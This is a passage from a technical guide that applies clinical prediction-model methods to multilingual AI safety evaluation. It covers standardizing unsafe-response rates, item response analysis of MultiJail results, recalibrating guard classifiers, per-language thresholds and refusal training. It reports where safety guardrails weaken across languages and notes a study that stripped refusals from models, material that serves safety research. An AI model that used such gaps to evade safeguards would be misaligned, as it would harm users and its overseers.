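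In the cardiovascular study, the median model-based c-statistic was 0.68, so the fall from 0.76 to 0.68 is due to differences in the patients, and the further fall to 0.64 is due to the models' poorer performance. By these medians, the patients account for two-thirds of the total fall. Gulati and colleagues estimate about half, perhaps because many models had no published c-statistic from development, so the medians cover different sets of validations. Van Calster and colleagues attribute only about a third to the patients, but they seem to have counted the step from 0.64 to 0.68, which is the part due to the models.

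The proportions also varied between groups of models. For models of heart attack and unstable angina, the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and the median model-based c-statistic was 0.71. Nearly all of the fall therefore came from differences in the patients, and little of it from faults in how the models ranked them.

A developer can calculate the same measure for a guard classifier if its scores are accurate probabilities. A chat model has no score, so the developer has to compare its unsafe-response rates another way.

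### Standardizing the unsafe-response rate

Suppose a developer sorts harmful prompts into those about physical harm and all others, and gets these invented results:

| Type of prompt | Share, English | Unsafe, English | Share, new site | Unsafe, new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 40% | 5% | 80% | 9% |
| Other | 60% | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| All | 100% | 3.2% | 100% | 7.6% |

The gap is 4.4 percentage points. Standardization calculates what the English rate would have been with the new site's mix of prompts:

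0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 2% = 4.4%

(It is a coincidence that this rate equals the gap.) The gap then divides into two parts:

Mix of prompts: 4.4 − 3.2 = 1.2 percentage points

Model's behavior: 7.6 − 4.4 = 3.2 percentage points

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the same split in a general form. For an unsafe-response rate, it is

change in rate = Σ (new share − old share) × old rate + Σ new share × (new rate − old rate),

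where each sum covers all types of prompt. The paper also recommends looking for subgroups with especially large declines. In this example, the whole change in behavior comes from the prompts about physical harm, since the rate for the others is 2% at both sites.

The split between behavior and mix depends on which mix of prompts the developer uses. With the English mix, the new site's rate would be 0.40 × 9% + 0.60 × 2% = 4.8%, so behavior would account for 1.6 percentage points of the difference and the mix for 2.8. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) instead compares sites on a shared distribution. If that distribution were halfway between the two mixes, with 60% of prompts about physical harm, the rates would be 3.8% at the English site and 6.2% at the new one, so behavior would account for 2.4 points and the mix for 2.0.

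All three splits are correct, but they suit different questions. A clinic at the new site should use its own mix, which shows that its rate would fall by 3.2 points if the model behaved as it does in English. The English mix gives a rate of 4.8%, which is what a translated English benchmark would have reported. The developer would then have seen well under half of the real gap.

These estimates need large samples. With 500 prompts per site, the 95% margin of error on the 3.2 points is about 3.4, so the developer couldn't rule out that the mix explains the whole difference. Using 2,000 prompts per site reduces the margin to about 1.7.

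### Weighting the English prompts

Two types of prompt are easy to compare in a table. But if the developer codes five topics, three levels of severity and four purposes, there are 60 combinations, and 500 prompts give only about eight for each. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, describe a more general method that weights each case by how typical it is of the new site. For an unsafe-response rate, the formulas are

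w(X) = Pr(new site | X) / Pr(English | X)

standardized rate = Σ w(X) × Y / Σ w(X).

X is the prompt's features, Y is 1 if the answer is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and the sums are over the English prompts. A membership model can estimate the probabilities, as long as it leaves out the outcome.

With samples of equal size, each physical-harm prompt in the example gets a weight of 0.80/0.40 = 2, and each other prompt gets 0.20/0.60 = 1/3. Out of 1,000 English prompts, 400 are about physical harm and 20 of those lead to unsafe answers. The other 600 lead to 12. The standardized rate is

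(20 × 2 + 12 × 1/3) / (400 × 2 + 600 × 1/3) = 44/1,000 = 4.4%,

the same as before.

The method needs a sample of requests from the new site but no labeled answers there, so a clinic could use it before launch. In simulations by Steingrimsson and colleagues, a prediction model's average squared error was 22.5 in the original population and 45.8 in the new one, and the weighted estimate of the new error was also 45.8. When they deliberately used a model of the wrong form, the error was 34.5 in the original population and 66.3 in the new one, and the weighted estimate was again correct. The weighting can therefore work even when the prediction model has the wrong form, but it depends on two other assumptions.

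One assumption is that cases with the same features have the same outcomes at both sites. When the sites use different languages, the developer is trying to find out whether this is true. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) makes the same objection to weighting in general, because the method assumes that outcomes depend on the features in the same way everywhere. The 4.4% is therefore a forecast of what would happen if only the requests changed. If the clinic later labels its own answers and finds 7.6%, the assumption made the forecast 3.2 points too low.

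The other assumption, called positivity, is that every kind of case at the new site could also occur at the original one. Matching on raw text violates this assumption across languages, because no Swahili message could have come from an English-only site. Pr(English | X) is then zero, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. The developer has to match on coded features instead, as with the membership model.

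In a simulation study, de Jong, Hoogland and colleagues used similar weights to estimate a prediction model's discrimination in a new population. The estimates were unbiased only when positivity held and the model used to calculate the weights allowed for non-linear effects. Positivity fails if patients ask about a herbal remedy that no English prompt resembles, so the clinic has to test those questions directly.

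Coarse features can also make a difference in requests look like a difference in behavior. Suppose half the English prompts about physical harm are about weapons, with 1% unsafe answers, and the other half are about overdoses, with 9%. The average is 5%, as in the table. If all the physical-harm prompts at the new site are about overdoses, the model's 9% rate there is the same as its English rate for overdoses. Standardizing by the finer topics would then attribute the whole 4.4-point gap to the mix of prompts.

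### Other reasons for a gap

A gap that remains after standardization may come from the measurement, for instance if the judge makes more mistakes in one language. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) separates problems that researchers can prevent from those inherent in the data. The preventable problems include overfitting, different definitions of the same variable, and using a model to answer the wrong question.

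Lasko and colleagues' example of a wrong question is a 1997 model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It estimated a patient's chance of survival with normal hospital care, but its developers wanted to know who could safely go home. Pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely than others to survive because doctors often sent them straight to intensive care. At home, they would have been in much greater danger. Later researchers corrected the model's weight for asthma by hand, but Lasko and colleagues argue that the real problem was the mismatch between what the model estimated and what its developers wanted to know. Similarly, if a developer uses refusals in chat to predict what a model will do with tools, a poor forecast doesn't prove that anything about the model has changed.

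Lasko and colleagues list changes in the mix of easy and hard cases among the problems that come with the data. They warn that someone could make a model look much better by adding easy cases to its test set. If a developer doubled the size of the English test by adding crude requests that the model always refuses, the model's unsafe-response rate would fall from 3.2% to 1.6%. Standardizing by severity would reveal that the drop came from the change in the mix of requests.

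### Prognosis, diagnosis and harm scores

Guard classifiers produce a score, so a change in case mix could affect their discrimination, calibration or both. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025) argues that which of these changes depends on whether the model predicts an effect from its causes or a cause from its effects.

Prognostic models usually predict an effect from its causes. A model might use age and cholesterol to predict a future heart attack. A hospital has more high-risk patients than a general practice, but two people with the same risk factors should have the same risk in both places. A model with accurate predictions therefore stays well calibrated, while its c-statistic changes with how much risk varies among the patients.

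Diagnosis usually means inferring a cause from its effects, such as a heart attack from chest pain. Heart attacks are more common among hospital patients, but they cause the same symptoms everywhere, so the c-statistic stays the same while the predicted probabilities become wrong. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease where researchers developed a model, and certain symptoms mean a 50% probability of having it. Where only 1% of patients have the disease, the same symptoms mean a probability of about 8%.

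If something else causes both the predictor and the outcome, neither measure is stable. For example, yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both.

van Amsterdam tested part of this theory on 1,170 published validations of 342 cardiovascular models. As predicted, changes in the c-statistic varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. The variance was 8.2 times as large, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 15.1. But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data included no calibration results, so half of the theory remains untested. Real models also often mix causes and effects. A diagnostic model may include age, which can cause a disease but isn't a symptom of it.

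A developer should be less impressed if both measures stay the same at a new site. Under this theory, a real change in case mix should alter one of them, so the two sites were probably too similar for a serious test.

A harm score could resemble a prognosis or a diagnosis, depending on what "harmful" means. If "harmful" means that the user intends harm, the intent causes the words, so the score resembles a diagnosis. At a site with fewer malicious users, the classifier would rank messages as well as before but give probabilities that are too high. If "harmful" means that raters would apply the label under a written guideline, the words cause the label, so the score is more like a prognosis. Its probabilities would stay accurate while its c-statistic changed. A score that predicts whether the chat model will give an unsafe answer is also like a prognosis, because the request causes the answer.

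Guard classifiers usually learn from labels that people or other models assign after reading a text, so prognosis is probably the better comparison within one language. However, calibration is guaranteed to stay stable only if the scores are right for every kind of message. A classifier whose scores are too high for medical questions and too low for political ones may look well calibrated on average until the mix of messages changes. Existing guard classifiers have large calibration errors, so this is a realistic concern.

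In a new language, the case mix changes, the classifier may interpret messages less accurately, and local raters may apply the guideline differently. Both measures could then get worse, whichever comparison is right.

### An item response model

A translated test set keeps the mix of prompts nearly constant, so a gap between languages must have other causes. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues looked for them with item response theory. Researchers in education use this method to separate how able a student is from how hard a question is. Here, the students are AI models and the questions are the 315 prompts in MultiJail, each in ten languages. The equation is

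log-odds(safe answer) = αi × [(θj + δjL) − (βi + γL + τiL)]

for prompt i, AI model j and language L.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θj | How safe the model is in general |
| δjL | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| βi | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γL | How much harder the language makes all prompts |
| τiL | How much harder this prompt is in this language than its English difficulty and the language would predict |
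| αi | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. Suppose α is 2, θ is 2 and β is 0.5. The log-odds in English are 2 × (2 − 0.5) = 3, so the probability of a safe answer is 95%. In Swahili, if δ is −0.2 and γ is 0.3, the log-odds for a typical prompt are 2 × (1.8 − 0.8) = 2, and the probability is 88%. For a prompt with a τ of 1, the log-odds are 0 and the probability falls to 50%.

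A nonzero τ is an example of differential item functioning. In an exam, this means a question is harder for one group of students than for equally able students in another. A mathematics question about baseball, for instance, might disadvantage students who don't know the rules.

γ and τ are difficult to separate. If every prompt is harder in Swahili, either the language is harder in general (γ) or each prompt has its own problem (τ). Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts that seemed to behave similarly in all ten languages, and assumed that τ was close to zero for these prompts and small for most of the others.

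The result depends on choosing good anchors. When the researchers simulated data in which a quarter of the prompts had language-specific problems, which made prompts harder as often as easier, about 1% of the chosen anchors were bad. But when half of the prompts were harder in the other languages and none were easier, 60% of the anchors were bad, slightly worse than choosing at random. So the method could fail if a translation made many prompts harder in the same way.

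The real data consisted of about 1.9 million answers. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, with up to four settings for how randomly each model chose its words, and ran every prompt ten times. This gave 61 configurations, which are not independent because different settings of the same model behaved much alike.

GPT-5.2 judged the answers. Models that refused requests involving one type of harm generally refused the others too, which supports using a single θ for each model. The support was strong on MultiJail but borderline on XSafety, which Zhang and colleagues used as a second test.

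### Models that were least safe in English

Unsafe-response rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% across the 61 configurations. English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of them: all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. When only one setting per model was counted, English was least safe for six of the 16 models, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Most GPT and Claude models were safer in English.

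Across all Grok configurations, 22.0% of English answers were unsafe, compared with 12.3% of Bengali ones. Poor comprehension doesn't seem to explain the difference. Another model flagged only 2.2% of Grok's answers in English and three low-resource languages as showing a failure to understand the prompt. Excluding these answers changed each language's unsafe rate by less than 1 percentage point.

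On XSafety, English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations, but these included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than on the other benchmark. The finding is therefore unlikely to be specific to Grok or to one benchmark, but a developer can't assume that a particular model will show the same pattern on other prompts. Nobody yet knows why some models are less safe in English.

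### Translation errors and cultural gaps

After accounting for the general difficulty of each language, Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese than in English. The figure was 34% for Swahili and 17% to 27% for the other languages. The largest gaps were often for prompts about theft, weapons and other physical harms. But the result for theft depends heavily on one prompt, about how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm, which accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps.

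The Bengali version of that prompt is about how to warm up a car. It is one of six severe mistranslations that native speakers found among the prompts with very large gaps. In another Bengali prompt, a question about selling drugs to children became one about selling medicine. In Chinese, a request to drug someone's drink became a request to drink it secretly. Models may answer these softened requests more readily, which could make them look less safe in those languages.

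Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated all 945 translations into their languages. They considered 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, which together make up 11% of the translations. This is a high rate for a benchmark that native speakers had translated.

Even so, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Most translations were good, so errors can't explain most of the differences between prompts, but they can completely distort the results for a few, as in the six bad examples. The average τ was 0.58 for poor translations and 0.13 for good ones, so a developer should reread the prompts with the largest gaps before drawing conclusions from them, even if the translations are excellent on average.

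Native speakers also reviewed 30 prompts that had perfect translations but very large gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of the 12 referred to American institutions, such as the FBI or Social Security numbers. Five sounded less threatening, less specific or different in formality in the other language. These mismatches may help explain the gaps, but the speakers didn't review similar prompts with small gaps. If 40% of those prompts also had mismatches, the mismatches wouldn't explain why some gaps are larger. Zhang and colleagues consider culture a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

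Some prompts were also questionable in English. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, and one asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Some judges could rate a model as unsafe for answering such a question helpfully.

### Forecasting a new language

Removing τ did not change the item response model's c-statistic of 0.875 for left-out languages, because nobody can know a prompt's specific problems in a language before testing it there. The forecast therefore relied on which models are safer and which prompts are harder.

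A simpler forecast based on each model's average rate scored 0.701, while forecasts that needed results from the left-out language scored 0.5, no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues did not include a forecast based on each prompt's average in the other languages, which would have been a fairer comparison. When they left out a whole family of AI models instead, the average for each prompt and language had a c-statistic of 0.863, compared with 0.834 for their method.

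A high c-statistic also doesn't show that the forecast gets the unsafe-response rate right. That rate depends on γ, which nobody can estimate without data from the new language, so the clinic would still have to test in Swahili.

The study is also limited to models available through commercial services, many of them small and now old, so its results may not apply to the open models that a clinic might run itself. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the judge's labels in each language, using Google Translate for most languages other than English. Thirty labels per language are too few to rule out differences in the judge's accuracy between languages.

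A clinic that tests only its own model sees only the combined effect of δ, γ and τ, so it can't separate them. It could run the same English and Swahili prompts on several other models. If most of them fail a prompt only in Swahili, a native speaker should reread that prompt before anyone tries to fix the model. If the other models handle the prompt safely in both languages, the problem is more likely in the clinic's own model.

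## Adjusting a guard classifier or a model for a new site

If the problem is in the clinic's own guard classifier or chat model, the clinic can try to correct it for Swahili speakers. When a risk model predicts badly, medical researchers often discard it and build another. Martin, Mamas and colleagues (2017) point out in *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* that this wastes information from earlier studies and makes overfitting more likely. They describe a series of updates that keep as much of the old model as possible.

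### Five levels of update

Each update changes the linear predictor, LP:

| Update | New linear predictor | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | LP | 0 |
| New intercept | a + LP | 1 |
| New intercept and slope | a + b × LP | 2 |
| Re-estimated coefficients | c0 + c1X1 + … + ckXk | k + 1 |
| Added predictors | c0 + c1X1 + … + ckXk + d1Z1 + … + dmZm | k + 1 + m |

A new intercept corrects predictions that are too high or too low on average. A new slope also corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. Only the last two updates can change how much each predictor counts relative to the others.

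Ratna, Bhattacharya and McLernon (2023), in *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth*, compared the first four levels on a model that predicts a couple's chance of having a baby through IVF. Its developers had used UK treatments from 1999 to 2008, and Ratna and colleagues tested it on 91,035 women who began treatment between 2010 and 2016. The average prediction was almost exactly right (O/E of 1.01), but the calibration slope was 0.74. These are some of the coefficients after each update:

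| Predictor | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Second cycle, compared with first | −0.239 | −0.239 | −0.178 | −0.226 |
| Sperm injected into the egg (ICSI) | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

The new slope multiplies every coefficient by about 0.74, so 0.216 becomes 0.161. Re-estimation showed that some coefficients had changed much more than others. ICSI raised the odds of a birth by 24% in the original model but made almost no difference in the newer data.

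Ratna and colleagues chose the re-estimated version because its calibration curve fitted best. It didn't rank couples any better, with a c-statistic of 0.67 compared with 0.68 before. For a second model, which doctors use after the first embryo transfer, a new intercept and slope worked best. They judged every update on the data they had used to fit it, which favors the more complex updates. They also had to estimate two missing predictors statistically, because the national registry had stopped collecting them.

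### Choosing how much to change

The closed testing procedure chooses between the first four levels with up to three statistical tests. Each test compares a simpler version with the fully re-estimated model, using twice the difference in their log-likelihoods, a measure of how well they fit the data:

1. Compare the original model with the re-estimated one. If the difference isn't significant, keep the original.
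2. Otherwise, compare the new-intercept version with the re-estimated one. If the difference isn't significant, change only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare the version with a new intercept and slope with the re-estimated one. If the difference isn't significant, use the new intercept and slope. If it is, re-estimate everything.

Suppose a simple guard classifier has five predictors, and the three test statistics are 40, 22 and 6. The 5% limits are 12.6, 11.1 and 9.5. Only the first two tests are significant, so the developer would use a new intercept and slope. Because the procedure stops at the first non-significant test, the chance of changing a model that needs no change stays at about 5%.

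A significant test doesn't guarantee better predictions for the next patients, though. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, took a model of death within a year of a lung transplant and updated it every three months from 2010 to 2015. Each update used about 456 patients, of whom about 60 died, and the researchers tested the result on the next quarter's patients. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better:

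| Strategy | Brier score | c-statistic | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| New intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Re-estimate everything | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

Re-estimating 15 numbers from 60 deaths produced predictions that were far too extreme, and the Brier score was no better than with no update. Closed testing did a little better with half as many updates, but it still re-estimated the whole model five times. When each update used two years of data, all four updating strategies had a Brier score of 0.114. A clinic with a few dozen harmful messages should therefore probably change only the intercept, or the intercept and slope, even if the tests select a larger update.

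### Recalibrating a guard classifier

To recalibrate a guard classifier for Swahili, the clinic needs labeled messages from its own service. It converts each score to log-odds, ln[score / (1 − score)], and fits a logistic regression that predicts the human label from that one number. Suppose the intercept is 0.2 and the slope is 0.6:

Score of 0.90: 0.2 + 0.6 × 2.20 = 1.52, or a probability of 0.82

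Score of 0.05: 0.2 + 0.6 × (−2.94) = −1.57, or a probability of 0.17

The original scores were too extreme in both directions. Recalibration also changes the cut-off. A recalibrated probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, which corresponds to original log-odds of −0.2/0.6 = −0.33, or a score of 0.42. To block every message that is more likely harmful than not, the clinic should block original scores above 0.42 instead of 0.5. Whether 0.5 is the right probability for blocking depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

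Recalibration with a positive slope keeps every pair of messages in the same order, so it doesn't change the c-statistic for Swahili. Suppose a harmful message about a local poison scores 0.30 and a harmless question about a painkiller scores 0.60. Their recalibrated probabilities are 0.42 and 0.61, so any cut-off that blocks the harmful message still blocks the harmless one. To change the order, the clinic would have to add information, such as whether the message names a local remedy, or retrain the classifier.

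Classifiers that sort messages into several categories are an exception. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, show that recalibration can change the ranking when there are more than two outcomes. With three, a model has two linear predictors, and each recalibrated one mixes both:

new LP1 = a1 + b1 × LP1 + g1 × LP2

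new LP2 = a2 + g2 × LP1 + b2 × LP2

That makes six numbers to estimate instead of two, so the clinic would need more labels.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested an even simpler correction, temperature scaling, on six general-purpose language models that classified content from seven safety benchmarks. It divides the log-odds by one number, the temperature, so it changes the slope but adds no intercept. This reduced the calibration error on held-out items by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so with that cut-off each model flags the same items as before. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items and OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful ones, and temperature scaling can't correct either problem. Adding an intercept could reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

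About half of Hu's items were harmful. If 1% of the clinic's messages are harmful, and its harmful and harmless messages otherwise resemble Hu's, the log-odds of each score should fall by ln(0.50/0.50) − ln(0.01/0.99) = 4.6, which turns a score of 0.90 into 0.08. The clinic should therefore fit its correction to a random sample of real messages. If it labels extra high-scoring messages to find more harmful ones, it has to weight them back to their true share of all messages.

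### One cut-off for several languages

A service that uses the same cut-off for several languages can miss far more harmful prompts in some than in others. *CultureGuard* reports that one existing classifier, Nemotron-Safety-Guard-V2, caught 70% of harmful XSafety prompts in English but only 11% to 24% in Arabic, German, French, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. If harmful prompts in those languages still score higher than harmless ones, a lower cut-off would catch many of them; otherwise, only a better classifier would help.

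Vangala and Vangala (September 2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, measured how much separate thresholds improve matters. They tested classifiers that sort news by topic and tweets by sentiment, mostly in African languages, and did not test safety filters. Their system labels a text automatically only when it is confident enough, and otherwise sends it to a person. They set the threshold in four steps:

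1. Take texts with known labels and record the probability that the classifier gave to each correct label.
2. Find the probability that about 90% of the correct labels reach or exceed.
3. For a new text, keep every label whose probability is at least that high.
4. If exactly one label remains, use it. If none or several remain, ask a person.

Coverage is the share of texts for which the correct label remains after the third step. With 90% coverage, at most 10% of all texts get a wrong automatic label.

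A single threshold for all 16 languages in the news test gave good coverage on average (90.2%), but coverage was only 77.5% in Somali, 83.7% in Tigrinya and 86.8% in Swahili, while it was 96.4% in Nigerian Pidgin. When Vangala and Vangala set a separate threshold for each language, without retraining, coverage was between 89.1% and 91.0% in all of them.

The drawback of separate thresholds is more human review. For the news classifier, the overall share of texts sent to a person rose from 6.6% to 10.1%. For Somali news, it rose from 9.5% to 42.9%, while the share of automatic Somali labels that were correct rose from 79.5% to 94.4%. With separate thresholds, 16.5% of Swahili texts needed review. The tweet classifier was much less accurate and already sent almost 60% of all tweets to review, so separate thresholds mainly moved the reviewers' work to the languages that needed it.

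Separate thresholds also reduced how often the tweet classifier labeled tweets by itself in languages it was not trained on, such as Oromo. With the shared threshold, it labeled 9.3% of Oromo tweets by itself and got 34% of those right, about the accuracy of picking among three labels at random. When Oromo had its own threshold, the classifier sent 97% of the tweets to people.

Between 100 and 200 labels per language were enough to choose the thresholds. With as few as 20, coverage was right on average but varied more between samples, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points compared with 2 for 200 labels. The source of the labels also mattered. Coverage in Moroccan Arabic was only 79.8% when the researchers chose the thresholds on the tweet benchmark's official development set and checked them on its official test set. The clinic should therefore label its own patients' messages,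 since a public benchmark could give it the wrong threshold.

A safety filter also needs a target other than overall accuracy, because if 1% of messages are harmful, a filter that passes everything is right 99% of the time. The clinic could apply the same idea to harmful messages alone. It would sort the scores of 100 harmful messages from highest to lowest and set the cut-off at the 91st. If future harmful messages are similar, the filter should catch at least 90% of them on average. But the clinic could have to read about 10,000 messages to find 100 harmful ones, and it would have to check separately how many harmless messages this cut-off blocks.

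### What recalibration can mean for a chat model

A chat model has no intercept that a clinic can change. The clinic can change the model's instructions, check or translate the messages, or have someone train the model further:

| Adjustment | Closest clinical equivalent | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Site instructions | A new intercept | More refusals of harmless requests, with different effects in each language |
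| Guard classifier in front of the model | A second model with its own intercept and slope | Harmless messages blocked |
| Translation into English and back | Measuring a predictor differently | Lost or altered meaning |
| Further training | Re-estimated coefficients | Lost abilities, or answers in the wrong language |

Instructions are the easiest adjustment to try. They greatly reduced harmful actions in Lumen-bench, but a prompt's effect can differ a lot between languages. Qin and colleagues tested a prompt-based defense on Llama 3 8B with the MultiJail prompts, counting both unsafe and invalid answers as failures. The failure rate fell from 70% to 14% in Swahili but rose from 11% to 43% in Thai, so the clinic would have to test its instructions in every language it serves.

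A guard classifier can cover many languages after training on only a few, at least on translated tests. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a small classifier on 13 languages, including Swahili, for use in 100. The larger of its two versions had an average F1 score of 86 in English and 83 to 86 in 11 low-resource languages it hadn't trained on. However, all the non-English test and training data were machine-translated. On a benchmark of cultural harms collected without translation, the same version scored only 57. A clinic that relied on the translated tests could greatly overestimate how well the classifier handles local harms.

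A model can work in its best language if each message is translated into English and the answer is translated back. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) found in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* that this made the answers of small Llama models more fluent and correct in low-resource European languages, but helped the 70B version little. They measured this on 50 everyday writing tasks per language, so the result doesn't show that translation makes refusals more reliable. A mistranslation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, as happened to the Bengali prompt about hot-wiring a car. A mistranslation could also change a dose in the reply.

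### Training refusals in more languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues also studied which languages to include in safety training. They started with two Llama models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, so that the models rarely refused. They then trained each on pairs of answers to harmful prompts, making the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The table shows the average unsafe-response rates on 1,400 new prompts per language, for six widely spoken languages and for six with fewer resources, such as Polish, Slovenian and Latvian:

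| Training | Pairs | 8B, widely spoken | 8B, fewer resources | 70B, widely spoken | 70B, fewer resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Refusals removed | | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six widely spoken languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
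| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training in all 12 languages clearly worked best for the 70B model. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training isn't enough, which is reasonable for that model, whose rate reached 19.8% in Slovenian. The conclusion fits the 8B model less well, because in the languages with fewer resources that model was safer after English-only training than after training in all 12. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of adding languages from the effect of adding examples, since the English-only set had a twelfth as many examples.

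With the English-only 8B model, the share of answers in the user's own language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. This is a serious side effect, because a low unsafe-response rate is less impressive if many users can't read the refusals. Scores on a general knowledge test changed very little, but the 8B model's answers became less fluent and less correct, mostly in languages with fewer resources. The 70B model's answers usually became more fluent but less correct.

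Qin and colleagues' self-distillation method needs no example answers. One model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a harmful request in English and in another language, with instructions to reason in English and answer in the other language, while the student receives the request only in the other language. Training moves the student's word probabilities toward the teacher's, with extra weight on words where the teacher's prediction is confident and the student's differs.

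The models were trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested in ten languages. For Llama 3 8B, the best version reduced the failure rate in Swahili from 69.5% to 4.1%, although Swahili was not in the training data. Qwen3 8B improved much less, from 94.9% to 63.8% with the better of two versions. Of that 63.8%, 57.1 points were invalid answers and only 6.7 were unsafe ones. Qwen could reason safely in English but often couldn't write a usable answer in Swahili, a problem that safety training alone won't fix.

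Llama's accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test stayed at 48% after self-distillation but fell to 18% after ordinary training on example answers, so the choice of method matters as much as the choice of languages. Self-distillation also requires a model that is already safe in English, so a model that is least safe in English, as the Grok models were on the same prompts, would be a poor teacher.

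Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, trained only a small part of each model. They looked for "safety neurons", in this case single rows or columns of the model's attention weights, that strongly affect its output on harmful English prompts but not on ordinary ones. They then trained only those neurons, less than 0.6% of the model's parameters, on refusals translated into several languages. The average unsafe-response rates on MultiJail were:

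| Model | Before | Safety neurons only | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.9% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 2.2% | 3.8% |

Training every parameter reduced Gemma's score on a general knowledge test from 79% to 13%, while training only the safety neurons left it at 79%. When the researchers left Bengali out of the training data, Llama's unsafe-response rate in Bengali still fell from about 70% to 15%, compared with 6% when they included it. Their comparison with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added parameters, is less reliable because the published LoRA results are identical for Gemma and Llama on both benchmarks, which is probably a copying error.

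Zhang, Xie and colleagues warn that their method could impose English-speaking norms on other cultures. Self-distillation carries the same risk, because both methods teach a model to behave in other languages as it does in English. That is useful for refusing requests for bomb-making instructions, but it won't teach the model the local rule about HIV disclosure from the earlier example. Exam scores also don't measure whether a model has started refusing harmless questions about medicines, so the clinic should repeat its over-refusal test after any safety training.

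All of these experiments used open models, mostly small ones. A clinic that rents a commercial model may not be able to train it, and would then have to rely on instructions, a guard classifier or translation.

### The case against automatic recalibration

In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to adjusting a model as soon as its calibration looks poor. In their example, Hospital A's model of cancer recurrence is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals evaluate tissue samples differently. If Hospital A's approach is the usual one, the model recalibrated for Hospital B will do worse than the original in most other places. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's approach, the original model will soon be better even at Hospital B.

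Recalibrating a guard classifier to faulty labels can make it worse. Suppose it predicts 40 harmful messages in a sample of 1,000 and the clinic's raters find 80. Recalibration would raise the scores until the totals matched, and the new calibration curve would look excellent. But if 40 of the 80 are ordinary questions about doses that the raters misjudged because of a vague guideline, the original total was right, and the clinic would now be blocking worried patients because of the raters' mistake. Something similar may have happened in hospitals. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that calibration shifted for models of delirium and sepsis. The researchers suspect the billing codes that defined those outcomes, though they didn't test this.

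A gap can also come from a real change that needs a different response. One prostate cancer model underestimated risk partly because doctors had begun taking 12 tissue samples instead of six, which finds more cancers. Similarly, harmful messages might increase because a new jailbreak is spreading among users. A lower cut-off would catch some of them but also block more harmless messages. Training the classifier to recognize the jailbreak would probably work better.

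Swaminathan and colleagues also doubt that every site needs its own correction, because a known cause can apply to many sites. If a classifier fails on abbreviated text messages, for instance, that would matter to clinics in other countries too. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that finding the cause takes expertise and data that may not be available. In the lung transplant study, simple recalibration improved predictions without anyone first finding out why they had worsened, so a clinic with an urgent problem shouldn't wait for a complete explanation.

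The clinic should at least check the labels first. Different raters should relabel a random sample of messages, including some on which the classifier and the first raters agreed, without seeing the scores or the earlier labels. The clinic should also check whether the gap comes mostly from one topic, one rater or one week. If the labels prove reliable, it can recalibrate the classifier, keep the original scores so that it can undo the change, and test the new version on messages that arrived after those used to recalibrate.

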